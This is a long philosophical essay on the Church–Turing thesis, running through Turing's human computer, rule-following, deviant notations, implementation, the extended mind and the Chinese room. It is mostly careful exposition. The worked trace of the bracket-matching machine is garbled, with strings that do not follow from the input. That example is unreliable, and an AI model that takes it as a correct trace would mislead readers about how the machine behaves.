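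The two sides also disagree about Turing's "oracle". In 1939 Turing imagined machines that consult an oracle, which supplies answers that no Turing machine can work out. Copeland counts these as machines that can do more than the universal machine. Hodges (2002), in *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, replies that Turing said the oracle "cannot be a machine", so a device that consults one is only partly mechanical. The phrase settles less than Hodges suggests, because Turing may have been using "machine" to mean "Turing machine", as Copeland shows he often did. In that case, he was saying only that no Turing machine could be an oracle.

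Both sides claim support from Church's remark about the human calculator. Shagrir and Copeland cite it as evidence that Church had human computation in mind, while Hodges emphasises that the calculator is there as a special case. Daylight (2021) suggests in *Church's Reception of Turing's 1936 Paper* that, until at least 1937, Church seems to have regarded mathematical objects as fictions that people construct to understand reality. If he thought of Turing's machines this way, his remark may not have been a claim about what engineers could build.

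In *Church's Thesis after 70 Years*, a review of the volume containing essays by Copeland and Hodges, Smith (2007) judged that Copeland clearly had the better of the exchange. That seems right about what Turing argued for. Every premise of his 1936 argument is about a person, and his silence about Church's wording is weak evidence that he accepted a much larger claim. Hodges admits in *Turing* (2002) that neither Church nor Turing analysed what a machine with "working parts" could be.

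He also cites a 1951 radio talk by Turing that counts somewhat against his own view. Turing said that a computer could imitate the brain only if the brain's behaviour is "in principle predictable by calculation", and mentioned an argument from quantum mechanics that it is not. Turing would hardly have needed this condition if he had thought it obvious that every physical machine is computable.

But Hodges's more modest claim, that nobody in the 1930s attached much importance to the distinction, is better supported. Church moved from machines to a human calculator within one sentence, without suggesting that the step needed an argument. Later usage has mostly followed him. Shagrir accepts that the thesis was originally about people, but shows that computer science textbooks since the 1970s have stated it for machines, often without mentioning a human computer.

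### The person as standard or as example

If Copeland is right, machines are measured against a person following rules with pencil and paper. An effective method is by definition one that such a person could carry out, so calling a laptop Turing complete means that, with enough storage, it could do everything the person could do by rule. If engineers built Németi's computer, the thesis would still hold, because nobody working with pencil and paper could imitate it.

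As Hodges reads Church's wording, the person is one finite machine among many, and counts as one for the same reason a box of relays does. Unless the relativistic computer broke one of the conditions of finiteness, it would then threaten the thesis, and the person would be one of the weaker machines.

Whether the thesis is about people or machines, the person can do the same calculations and needs both materials and instructions. Church's calculator has paper and instructions, and Post's worker has boxes and directions. The two readings differ over what it takes to follow an instruction. If people set the standard, following a rule is primarily something people do, and a machine only reproduces the results. This fits Wittgenstein's remark that Turing's machines are really humans who calculate. If the person is just another machine, making the changes that the table specifies is enough to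 follow a rule, and relays can do that too.

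## Whether written rules have the property without anyone to follow them

Both readings of Church assume that something follows the instructions, either a person or a box of relays. On a formal view, universality does not require anything to follow them. A card with a universal machine's table written on it is universal even if it never leaves a drawer.

### The argument from the definition

The case for the formal view starts from the definition of Turing completeness, which is about the functions a set of rules can compute. The step function alone determines what the rules produce from a given starting string. The definition does not mention an operator, so the rules satisfy it whether or not anyone carries them out.

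Mathematicians do work this way. Turing examined his universal machine's table to establish what the machine could do, before any device existed that could run it. The same is true of small machines. If the two-state machine described earlier starts on a square that holds a 1, with the rest of the paper blank, it stops after four steps and leaves three 1s, and this was true before anyone worked it out.

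Programmers similarly distinguish a language from its implementations. The definition of a language such as Pascal fixes what counts as a program and what each program should do. An implementation is software that makes a particular computer behave as the definition requires. If a correct program gives the wrong answer, programmers look for a bug in the implementation rather than change the language. They can also show that a language is Turing complete before anyone has implemented it, and deleting every implementation would not make the language less powerful. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, lists Pascal programs alongside Turing machines and cellular automata as abstract computations that a physical system may or may not implement.

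Every implementation also has limited memory, so the language allows some computations that the implementation can't complete. But a language is defined in a document, and people have to know how to read it.

### What the marks on the card mean

The table on the two-state card, for example, doesn't show that 0 stands for a blank square. Someone who has only the card might take 1 to mean a blank and 0 to mean a stroke. Starting in state A on blank paper, this person would look up "scanning 1", leave the square blank, move left and go to state B. There the person would look up "scanning 1" again, leave that square blank too, move right and halt. The run would take two steps instead of six, and the paper would still be blank.

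A key to the symbols would exclude this reading, but the key would itself be more marks, which someone might also misread. Wittgenstein turned this into a paradox in *Philosophical Investigations*. A rule seems unable to determine what anyone should do, because whatever they do will agree with the rule on some interpretation.

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known version in 1982. In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 has to work out 68 + 57. The answer should be 125, but a sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant a different function, which matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past answers fit both functions, and any instructions the person once learned contain words that raise the same doubt. Sprevak (2008) points out in *Kripke’s paradox and the Church–Turing thesis* that the paradox arises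 for any other word too. "Move right" might mean "move right for the first million steps and then left", and nothing that happens in the first thousand steps would count against that reading.

The paradox is a problem for the formal view, but it is also a problem for the view that the person has the property, because Kripke's original question was about a person. If nothing determines which step function the card expresses, nothing determines which one the person is following either. Kripke argued that the person's dispositions cannot settle the matter, because they are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes.

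Wittgenstein's own answer was that people can follow a rule without interpreting it. They learn through training, as we learn to follow signposts, and a shared practice of using the rule shows what counts as following or breaking it. On this account the card's meaning does depend on people, but a card in a drawer can still have meaning because people elsewhere use cards like it.

Defenders of the formal view can also say that universality belongs to the table as a mathematical object, which assigns a move to each pair of state and symbol, and that the card is only one way of writing it down. This makes the ink irrelevant, but it also means that the card itself is not universal.

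### Strange ways of writing numbers

Agreeing on the moves does not settle which numbers the strings stand for. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, gives the example of a machine that doubles a row of strokes. If *n* strokes stand for *n*, the machine computes 2*n*. Some textbooks use *n* + 1 strokes for *n*, so that zero is written as one stroke, and then the same machine computes 2*n* + 1. For example, it turns the three strokes for 2 into the six strokes for 5.

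This difference is harmless, because the same functions are computable under either convention. But some notations do change which functions are computable. Suppose we use the even rows of strokes, in order, as names for the primes, and the odd rows as names for all the other numbers:

| Strokes in the row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number it stands for | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

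A device can now tell whether a number is prime just by checking whether the number's row is even, and a finite automaton with two states can do this. For primes this is just a trick, since we can draw up the list by rule. But Rescorla's construction works for any infinite set of numbers that also leaves infinitely many out, including the code numbers of all the Turing machines that eventually halt. With that notation, the same two-state automaton correctly decides which machines halt, which no Turing machine can do in the usual notation.

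In *Deviant Encodings* (2003), Copeland and Proudfoot described several related techniques for "solving" the halting problem, some of which depend on the input notation and others on the output notation. Rescorla notes that if the two notations may differ, every function on the numbers becomes computable under some pair of them.

The automaton is useless in practice. To use it on machine 17, someone must first find the row of strokes that stands for 17, and whether that row has an even or odd number of strokes depends on whether machine 17 halts. Rescorla objects that nothing in Turing's analysis rules out this notation. Turing's premises limit what a person can see, remember and change, but not what the symbols can stand for. Rescorla would therefore add a condition that the person must be able, in principle, to work out mechanically which number a symbol denotes. But Turing was supposed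 to be explaining what "mechanically" means, so adding this condition makes the explanation circular.

If we tried to avoid the problem by counting a function as computable only if it is computable in every notation, almost no function would qualify, not even doubling. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro proved that, for all but finitely many inputs, a function that does qualify must either always give the same value or return the input unchanged.

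In *Deviant encodings and Turing’s analysis of computability*, Copeland and Proudfoot (2010) defended Turing with a principle they called Turing's Notational Thesis (quoted in Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022), *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*). According to this thesis, a human computer who writes numbers as rows of strokes can do any numerical job that a human computer can do. If this is right, we can define computability in terms of strokes without excluding any of those jobs, and we can ignore the deviant notations.

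Rescorla replied in a 2012 article, listed on PhilPeople, that this does not succeed. He objected that strokes are a poor way to calculate with large numbers. He also pointed out that someone who knows stroke notation but has never heard of Roman numerals could believe that a function is computable in strokes without having any opinion about whether it is computable in Roman numerals, so the two ideas can't be the same. In 2007 he had already argued that we accept decimal numerals because we can read them, and that our being able to translate them into strokes only follows from that.

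The practical objection to strokes is weak. The answer to 52⁴ would take 7,311,616 marks, but as Shapiro and colleagues say, the theory is about ideal human computers who never run out of paper or patience. They prefer Shapiro's 1982 test, which accepts a notation if there is a rule for getting from each numeral to the next. Strokes, decimals and Roman numerals pass. The halting notation fails, because anyone who could count in it by rule could count up to 17, check whether the row was even, and so learn whether machine 17 halts. Rescorla agrees that the importance of counting strongly supports this test. But he still thinks being able to read the notation is more fundamental, and shows that a notation can meet one condition without the other if a number may have several names.

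This dispute is about whether Turing explained what "computable" means. Rescorla accepts the thesis that a function of numbers is computable only if a Turing machine can compute it in an ordinary notation. The formal view can allow that a table computes a function of numbers only relative to a notation, and that we judge notations by what people could in principle do with them, since nobody has to be using the notation at the time. The question of notation doesn't arise if the task is only to turn strings into other strings, and Rescorla concedes that Turing may well have analysed that kind of computation successfully.

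### "Humans who calculate"

Turing attended Wittgenstein's lectures on the foundations of mathematics in 1939, and *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI* mentions an offprint of Turing's 1936 paper among Wittgenstein's own papers. In 1947 Wittgenstein wrote of Turing's machines: "These machines are humans who calculate." He added that one could also express what Turing says as games, and that the interesting games would be those whose rules lead to nonsensical instructions. One of his examples is the order to go on in the same way, given to someone who has got into a circle. Similarly, a card that reads only "Do what this card tells you to do" gives the reader nothing to do, even though every word on it is clear.

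Wittgenstein may not have meant this as criticism. Floyd (2012), in *Wittgenstein's diagonal argument*, notes that most commentators have read the remark as an attack on Turing's philosophy of mind, but argues that it bears directly on the foundations of mathematics and that Wittgenstein was elaborating Turing's ideas. Lupacchini (2026) thinks the remark captures the core of Turing's argument for his definition.

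Shanker's *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the nature of Church's thesis* (1987) used the remark against Turing. According to the blog essay *What Does “Computing” Mean?*, Shanker argued that Turing confused following a rule with merely behaving as a rule describes. A planet's orbit fits an equation, but the planet isn't following the equation and can't get it wrong. Someone adding 7 and 5 can make a mistake, such as writing 3 in the units column instead of 2. We can correct them by pointing to the rule, which they can also cite to justify an answer or teach to someone else. A relay with a stuck contact might also produce a 3, but only because of its physical condition. We call the result an error because someone wanted the relay to add.

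Turing tried to divide calculation into steps so simple that they require no understanding. Shanker objects that a step cut off from justification and correction becomes a causal recipe and is no longer a rule. If he is right, the marks in the drawer are rules only because people calculate with marks like these, and a machine only stands in for those people.

The reply is that the mathematics depends only on the pattern of moves. A proof that a table is universal is about which configuration follows which, so it doesn't matter whether whatever carries out the moves could justify them. Similarly, if White can force checkmate in three moves from some position, that is true even if nobody plays it out, or if two programs that understand nothing do. Chess might not exist without people who play it and object to illegal moves, but that doesn't change whether White can force checkmate.

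Shanker could accept much of this, because he objected to what Turing said about human calculation, which he separated from the mathematics of Turing's paper. His objection has more force against someone who concludes, because a table is universal, that a device carrying out the table's steps is calculating. The formal view doesn't require that conclusion. It allows that a card in a drawer isn't calculating anything, and it leaves open what would have to happen for something to be calculating.

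### Being, implementing and simulating a Turing machine

When people say something is a Turing machine, they may mean any of three things. Strictly speaking, a Turing machine is a mathematical object with an endless tape, so no physical system is one. A physical system implements a Turing machine if it actually goes through that machine's steps. A system simulates a Turing machine if it uses a description of the machine to produce what the machine would produce.

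A person who follows the two-state machine's card implements that machine. If they instead follow a universal machine's card, with the two-state table written in code on the paper, they implement the universal machine and simulate the two-state one. Church's remark that a human calculator can be regarded as a kind of Turing machine is most plausible if it means that the calculator implements one.

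A simulation doesn't always have the properties of what it simulates. As Chalmers says, a computer model of a hurricane is not a hurricane. But he argues that a simulation does reproduce any property that depends only on the pattern of causes among a system's parts, and going through a machine's steps seems to be such a property. The universal machine may need hundreds of small steps to write out each new configuration of the two-state machine. If we group those small steps and count each group as one step, the person following the universal machine's rules is also implementing the two-state machine. Someone who remembers that the answer is four 1s and simply writes them down hasn't implemented either machine.

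If implementation is defined loosely, far too many things count as implementing a machine. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any physical system implements every finite automaton. John Searle claimed in 1990 that one could regard his wall as implementing the word processor WordStar.

Putnam's reasoning would apply to the desk as follows. The six-step run passes through seven configurations. A rock is always changing slightly, and we assume it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We record its state at noon and at each of the next six minutes, then label these states with the seven configurations in order. Whenever the rock was in the state labelled A0, it next went into the state labelled 1B0, as the table requires, and each later step also follows the table until the halt.

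Chalmers replies that a physical system implements a computation only if its states map onto the formal states in such a way that, for every transition, being in the first physical state would reliably cause the system to enter the next. This includes transitions that never came up. If the first square had held a 1, the person with the card would have stopped after four steps and left three 1s. Nothing in the rock corresponds to that 1, or would have made the rock behave differently if it had been there. According to *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Putnam's rock implements only a single run.

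Chalmers also requires each component of a configuration, including every square of the tape, to correspond to a separate element of the physical system, such as a distinct region. He needs this because, as he admits, a repaired version of Putnam's argument works for automata without inputs, whose states have no separate parts. An accidental match is very unlikely when states have separate parts, because a system with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ transitions to match.

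Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. Bishop and Chalmers were arguing about whether running a program could be enough for a mind. A trace is not enough for universality, because a universal machine has to give the right result for every coded table and every input, and no single run includes them all. Universality therefore depends partly on what the machine would have done in other cases.

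Other philosophers think that implementation depends on how someone describes the system. In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Schweizer holds that it depends purely on what an observer ascribes to the system. *Computation in Context* (2024) takes an intermediate view, that a system implements a computation only relative to a scheme for labelling its states, but that there can be good reasons for using a particular scheme. When a person follows rules with pencil and paper, there is a very good reason to use a particular scheme, because the person is already using its labels. For example, they find the entry for 1 by looking at a mark shaped like a 1.

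The marks don't have to stand for numbers. Chalmers points out that a table filled in at random may have no sensible interpretation, yet a system could still implement it. We need to know how the marks represent numbers to decide which function of numbers someone is computing, but not to decide whether they are implementing a particular table.

### Slips and boredom

The person, the card and the paper together meet Chalmers's condition for implementing the two-state machine. The squares are separate regions of the paper, the current state is in the person's head or on a note, and the person makes each configuration lead to the next by following the card. The card alone implements nothing, because it does not go from one configuration to another by itself. The same person would implement a different machine with a different card. Chalmers mentions this ability in passing, as a laborious way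 to "program" a brain by conscious rule-following, and considers it fairly incidental to what brains do.

Boredom doesn't matter as long as the person keeps going, because the mapping can group many physical states under one formal state. Being alert, sleepy or distracted all count as state A if they lead to the same move.

A person who would get up and leave after an hour is a harder case. From then on, the same state and symbol would no longer produce the same move, so on a strict reading of the condition, the person would not have been implementing the whole table even before leaving. But a laptop also stops when its battery runs out, and we don't conclude that it was never running its program. The condition must assume that certain background circumstances continue, such as a supply of power for the laptop and something like Turing's "strict discipline" for the person.

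Slips raise the question of how reliably a person must follow the rules to count as implementing a machine. Suppose a very careful person makes one mistake in every million steps, at random. They will almost always get the six-step run right, and by any ordinary standard they are implementing the two-state machine. But in the five-state busy beaver run they would make about 47 mistakes on average, and the chance of making none is about one in 300 billion billion. Computability theory avoids this difficulty by idealising the person, who, as Shagrir explains in *Effective Computation by Human and Machine*, makes no errors.

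A slip that follows a pattern is different. Suppose someone always misreads 1 as 0 when tired, and tires in a regular way. This person meets Chalmers's condition for a longer table, with extra states for being tired, and follows that table without mistakes. The causes alone don't make the card's table the correct one. To say that the person misread a 1, we have to consider what they were trying to do, or what they agreed to do when they took the card. Shanker's point about rules does apply to the person at the desk in this case. It applies equally to a laptop with a faulty chip, which we can call faulty only by comparing it with what its designers intended.

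## The person alone and the person with paper

The simplest way to match a person at a desk to a Turing machine is to count the person as the control and the paper as the tape. On this view neither is universal alone, because paper does nothing by itself and a person with a fixed number of states of mind and no paper is a finite automaton. The rules are part of the control, since the person has either memorised them or keeps looking at them.

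The psychologist Andrew Wells, in *The External Tape Hypothesis*, his doctoral thesis of 1994, illustrated this division of labour with a machine that checks whether the brackets in a row match up. It has three states:

- In the first state, it moves right until it finds a closing bracket, replaces it with an X and enters the second state.
- In the second state, it moves left until it finds an opening bracket, replaces that with an X too and returns to the first state. If it reaches a blank square instead, the brackets don't match.
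- When the first state brings it to the blank at the right-hand end, it enters the third state and moves left again, looking for any opening bracket left over.

Given(()), the machine changes the row to (X(()), then XX(()), XX((X), XX(XX), XX(XXX and finally XXXXXX, and reports that the brackets match.

Wells pointed out that this machine has two kinds of memory. The Xs on the tape show which brackets it has dealt with. The second state is also a memory, because the machine enters it only on finding a closing bracket and stays in it until the search ends. But this state can record only that one bracket needs a partner. A person without paper who heard the brackets read aloud would have to count how many were still open, and would need a different state of mind for each number.

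### The external tape hypothesis

Wells applied the same division to human thought in general. He hypothesized that a person's brain and nervous system are the control of a Turing machine, and that selected parts of their surroundings are its tape. For example, someone who has to walk to the first set of traffic lights and turn left is like a machine that moves along its tape until it finds a particular symbol and then changes direction.

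Wells was arguing against what he called the generic theory, which puts both the control and the tape inside the brain. Putnam, for instance, imagined a machine whose sense organs print reports on its tape, and whose limbs move when it prints certain symbols there. If people are like this, and the inner tape has no limit, then a person could be universal without paper, which Wells's view rules out.

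Wells thought his version was closer to Turing's, because Turing's tape stood for the paper someone calculates on. He also cited Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 compared networks of simplified neurons with Turing machines, but only networks "furnished with a tape" and the means to scan it and act on it. *The Computational Theory of Cognition* likewise describes the networks themselves as technically finite automata, or Turing machines without tapes. This supports Wells less than it seems to, because it shows only that any tape in the head must be limited, not that there isn't one. A laptop with no external storage is also, strictly speaking, a finite automaton, but we still divide it into a processor and a memory.

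Wells answered several objections, including the claim that a control that reacts only to what is in front of it could not plan or deliberate. He replied that a brain has so many states that its reactions can depend on past events in very complicated ways. The number of possible patterns of ten billion neurons, each either firing or at rest, is about three billion digits long. He also suggested that people develop internal descriptions of their dealings with the world and think with those, but conceded that this may weaken the most radical version of his hypothesis, because it allows some symbols into the head.

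Another objection is that the world doesn't work well as a Turing machine's tape. The machine has a finite alphabet, but the philosopher Robert Kirk pointed out that there is no definite limit to what could count as a 3. A pattern of stones in the desert or a vapour trail could count as one. Wells replied that these may be combinations of simpler symbols, like the coded symbols on a universal machine's tape.

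The computer scientist Yorick Wilks raised three further problems. The first is that the world, unlike a tape, cannot run backwards. Wells answered that a tape can't either, in the relevant sense. A reel of film can, because its frames are in the order someone shot them, but the position of a square on a tape doesn't show when anyone wrote on it. The second problem is that the world is never blank. Wells replied that a tape doesn't have to be blank either, and that a universal machine's tape must not be.

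Wells considered the third problem the most important. A machine's table includes the same symbols that appear on its tape, so the hypothesis seems to imply that the brain contains copies of everything we perceive from the start, which would make perception trivial. He replied that a table only describes a control, and that the control itself need not contain any symbols. A lock, for example, responds to the right key without containing a picture of it.

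Wells developed these ideas in a 1998 paper and in the book *Rethinking cognitive computation* (2006). The psychologist Susan Blackmore reviewed the book for Times Higher Education in *Conjure a sheep out of thin air* (2006). She explained that it treats the mind as a finite automaton rather than a universal machine, and gives the environment's structure as much importance as the brain's. She welcomed the approach but complained that Wells had ignored similar recent theories.

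Most of the objections arise because Wells treats the world at large as a tape. They hardly apply to a person at a desk, whose paper has squares, a short list of symbols and no marks that change by themselves. But this case doesn't quite fit the hypothesis either, because the card is outside the brain, and so is the current state if the person writes a note of instructions after every step.

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins made a broader charge in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). As he restates it in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, cognitive science made a "fundamental category error" by mistaking the properties of a person interacting with a social and material world for properties of whatever is inside the person.

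Hutchins studied navigators on a US Navy ship who still worked on paper charts. To find the ship's position, they measured the directions of three landmarks and drew a line on the chart for each. Two lines are enough to fix a position, and the third is a check. The three usually form a triangle, and a large triangle means something has gone wrong. The navigators had to read a bearing, line up a plotting tool, draw a line and look at where the lines crossed. Someone who knew only their results might wrongly credit them with impressive mental geometry.

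The same mistake is easy to make about universality. Turing described what people can do with squared paper, so his description doesn't show that the head alone has the power of a universal machine. Hutchins admitted that his book did not adequately describe how the abilities of a whole system arise from the interaction of its parts. A Turing machine doesn't present this problem, because the table and the contents of the tape completely determine what the control and tape do together.

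### Where Turing put memory

In *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior*, Eli Dresner argues that it is anachronistic to read the tape in Turing's 1936 paper as the machine's memory, as people usually do today. Near the start of that paper, Turing justified his definitions by the fact that human memory is necessarily limited. This would be baffling if the tape were the memory, because the tape is the only part of the machine that has no limit.

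Sieg had also found the remark puzzling. He wrote in 1994 that a limit on memory motivated none of Turing's restrictions, but he suggested an indirect connection. If memory had no limit, a person could read a long string in small pieces, combine them mentally, and operate on the whole string at once. Limiting how much the person can see at a glance would then achieve very little.

Dresner finds a simpler explanation a few lines later in Turing's paper. Turing wrote that the machine is "directly aware" of only one symbol, but that by changing its state it can "effectively remember" some of the symbols it has scanned before. So memory is in the states, and it is limited because there are finitely many of them. In the machine that added 47 and 85, for example, the state for "seven so far" was a memory of the 7 because it affected which digit the machine would write later, even though it contained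 no copy of the 7.

On this reading, Turing treated symbols as being outside the head in 1936. The tape was like a notebook that anyone could look at, and computation was something people did in public. Dresner adds that Turing changed his mind after the war, when he too came to associate memory with the tape.

Dresner's explanation seems better than Sieg's because it relies only on what Turing wrote in the same passage. It also supports the view that the person is the control, since a person can remember only a limited amount but can write down any amount. But it explains only how Turing described someone calculating. Turing did not argue that people cannot picture a row of digits and work on it in their heads.

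### Whether the line falls at the skin

People can calculate without paper. Someone multiplying 23 by 4 in their head might picture the 2 at the end of the answer, carry the 1, put a 9 in front of the 2 and read off 92. The imagined 2 serves the same purpose as a written one. We can describe it as part of a complicated state of mind or as a symbol on a very short inner tape. Both descriptions give the same result, so the mathematics doesn't require us to count everything inside the person as control and only the paper as tape.

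Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that thinking can extend beyond the body. By their parity principle, a part of the world is part of the thinking when it does a job that we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head. One of their examples is long multiplication with pen and paper.

In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second mentally and about 0.3 seconds with the game's rotation button, including the time to select the button. They found that players often rotate a shape on the screen to work out whether it will fit, not just to position it.

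In such cases, Clark and Chalmers argued, the person and the external object form a "coupled system". Each affects the other, and without the object the person would be less capable, just as they would be without part of their brain. One objection is that our real mental abilities are the ones we take everywhere. They replied that an external object can be just as reliably available, and that even brains lose abilities temporarily, for example during sleep. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in the notebook he always carries. They argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as someone with an ordinary memory would have believed it before recalling it.

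If this is right, the paper can be part of the thinker, and then it makes little difference whether we call the person universal or the person and paper together. The argument works better for Otto's notebook, though, than for blank sheets still in a cupboard. Otto relies on his notebook all the time, whereas the person at the desk has not yet used those sheets. Yet universality depends on being able to fetch more of them whenever the work requires it.

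In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock the idea of the extended mind with a riddle that asks why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers that it was coupled to a mathematician. They call it the coupling-constitution fallacy to infer that a thing is part of a thinker because the two interact closely. The neurons that make a muscle contract interact closely with the muscle, but they are not part of it.

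Adams and Aizawa say we need a theory of what makes a process cognitive in order to say what belongs to the thinker. They propose that a cognitive process must involve some content that does not depend on convention. A written 7 means seven because people have agreed that it does, but Adams and Aizawa think thoughts get their meaning in some other way.

Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. They seem to be right, since the parity principle appeals to the job the paper does, not just to its being coupled to someone. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* identifies a different weakness. One could equally well adopt a parity principle that favours the head, and we could choose between the two only if we already knew whether the mind extends.

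We can answer the question about universality without deciding whether the paper is part of the person. It can be part of the system that computes even if it isn't. To serve as a tape, the paper only has to hold marks that the person can read and change.

The marks also have to be ones the control will read again. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, explain this by comparing a Turing machine to a thermostat. If the sensor is in one house and the radiator is in another, the sensor affects the radiator but not the other way round. If both are in the same house, the radiator warms the air around the sensor, and the air becomes a link in a closed circuit. An ordinary Turing machine forms a closed circuit with its tape, because what it writes affects what it later reads. Villalobos and Dewhurst contrast this with a machine that reads from one tape and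 writes on another, and so never reads its own marks.

Villalobos and Dewhurst wanted to show that a computing machine can be autonomous in the sense used by enactivists, who usually reject computational accounts of the mind. Their two-tape machine also illustrates that paper makes a person more powerful only if they read what they have written. The machine reads one tape and writes on the other, so it never reads its own writing. However long the tapes are, and however many times it goes back over the input, it can answer only the yes-or-no questions about its input that a finite automaton could. For example, it can't check whether brackets nested to any depth are matched, because it has no way to cross them off.

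Villalobos and Dewhurst also explain why the system does not include everything in the room. A person calculating needs air to breathe, but the air only makes the calculation possible and is not a component of it.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument about what belongs to a person and what belongs to a larger system is about understanding. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines sitting in a locked room with a large stock of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside send in more symbols, which, without his knowing it, are questions about a story. By following the rules, he sends back answers that they cannot tell from a native speaker's. Searle says he would still not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running these rules as a program would have nothing that he lacks, so he concludes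 that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle in the room is what Turing called a paper machine. The most common objection to Searle's argument, the systems reply, is that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009) defends a similar idea by treating the room as an extended cognitive system of the kind Clark describes.

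In *The Chinese Room Argument*, Damper discusses Copeland's more cautious point that, whether or not the room understands Chinese, the man's failure to understand it does not imply that the room fails too. One might as well argue that an organisation has no taxable assets in Japan because one of its clerks has none. Damper objects that the comparison is poor because company law creates organisations that can own things as individuals do. But the example still shows that this form of argument is invalid, which is all Copeland needs.

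Searle argued that the whole room lacks what the man lacks. With universality, it is easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that the person can do whatever the whole can do, or that a language model alone can do whatever it can do together with the program that repeatedly runs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium doing small calculations with binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, but this doesn't show that any one of them can translate Portuguese.

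The story was meant to show that the stadium did not really think, and Searle would have agreed, but neither claim is about computational power. Searle accepted that the man in the room carries out the program, and denied only that this makes anyone understand Chinese. A system can be Turing complete without anyone understanding its symbols. If the rules in the room were a universal machine's table, the man, the rules and an endless supply of paper would together be Turing complete.

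### Memorising everything

Searle answered the systems reply by saying that the man could memorise the rules and the stock of symbols and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. So, Searle argued, the system doesn't understand it either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Otto's case in reverse, since Otto moves part of his memory into a notebook and the man in the room moves his notebooks into his memory. It also reports that David Cole and Ned Block deny that the man would become the system and think the result would be more like two people sharing one head. For example, if someone asked him in Chinese what he had for breakfast, the answer would depend on the program, not on what he had eaten. Restrepo (2012) disagrees with most of Searle's critics and argues in *Computers, Persons,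 and the Chinese Room* that the man's own mental properties are what matter.

Whatever memorising does for understanding, it can greatly reduce the man's computational power, depending on what he memorises. If he learns only the rules by heart, which is possible because there are finitely many, the whole control is in his head and he can still compute as much as before with paper. But if he also gives up the scratch paper, he can no longer fetch another sheet when he needs one, and he has only as much space as his memory provides.

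Suppose he memorises the table of the universal machine with four states and six symbols, and can reliably picture a tape of twenty squares. There are 6²⁰ ways to fill the squares, and for each of these the machine can be in any of four states and at any of twenty positions, which makes about 290 million billion configurations. Like any machine with a fixed-length tape, he is therefore a finite automaton, although a very large one.

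He faces a similar limit with brackets. If he can remember a number of up to six digits, he can keep count of up to 999,999 open brackets while someone reads the row aloud. If one more opens, he loses count, but with a pencil he could write a seventh digit.

Short conversations would probably never reveal this limit. The programs Searle had in mind answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a man who leaves a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt. Someone with a large enough memory might run one of these programs without paper. Assuming that he could run any program is a much bigger step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sprevak has objected to the idea that any system can run any program, and his objection clearly applies to someone with a limited memory and no paper.

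Hofstadter, whose view Damper also discusses, objected that no human being could simulate such a program at anything like the required speed. Defenders of Searle usually reply that practical limits don't matter in a thought experiment. One could similarly say that if we ignore that real paper is finite, we should ignore the limits of memory too, in which case the man would be universal without any equipment.

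That is a consistent position, but it requires a different idealisation. Another sheet of paper leaves a person's rules and number of states of mind unchanged, but a memory that can grow without limit changes the person and removes the limit that Turing used to justify his definitions. Even then, the person would need both a finite control and an unlimited store, though both would be in the head.

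A person can also be universal without paper in a more ordinary sense. We say that a pianist can play a sonata even when there is no piano in the room, meaning that they could play it if they had one. Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine suggests a similar ability, since someone who can follow any table needs only writing materials to carry out any computation. Searle's man would still have this ability outdoors without paper, but he would need paper to carry out a long enough calculation.

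## How a bounded step, repeated from outside, can compute everything

With enough paper, the person's part in a computation can be very small. Turing's desultory worker did only one step at a sitting, but still had to find the right square, read a note and follow it. An even more limited worker would be enough if one string held the whole configuration. At each sitting, the worker would read the string once from left to right while writing out the next configuration. A finite automaton can do this for any Turing machine. Each pass does very little, but if something outside the automaton keeps feeding its output back in, repeated passes can compute anything a Turing machine can.

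### Rewriting a configuration in one pass

The two-state machine's record contains everything needed to continue the computation. In 1B0, for example, the state letter B stands just before the scanned 0. A step changes the string only around the state letter. Esparza and Krasotin (2025), in *Regular Model Checking for Systems with Effectively Regular Reachability Relation*, use this fact to simulate Turing machines with regular transition systems, in which a finite automaton can check whether one string may follow another. Engineers use such systems to model protocols for any number of devices.

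For the two-state table, the changes are as follows, where x is whatever symbol comes just before the state letter.

| Entry | Move | Change in the string |
|---|---|---|
| A on 0 | right | A0 becomes 1B |
| B on 1 | right | B1 becomes 1H |
| A on 1 | left | xA1 becomes Bx1 |
| B on 0 | left | xB0 becomes Ax1 |

At the left end of the string there is no x, so a blank takes its place and A1 becomes B01. If a right move leaves the state letter at the end of the string, a blank goes after it.

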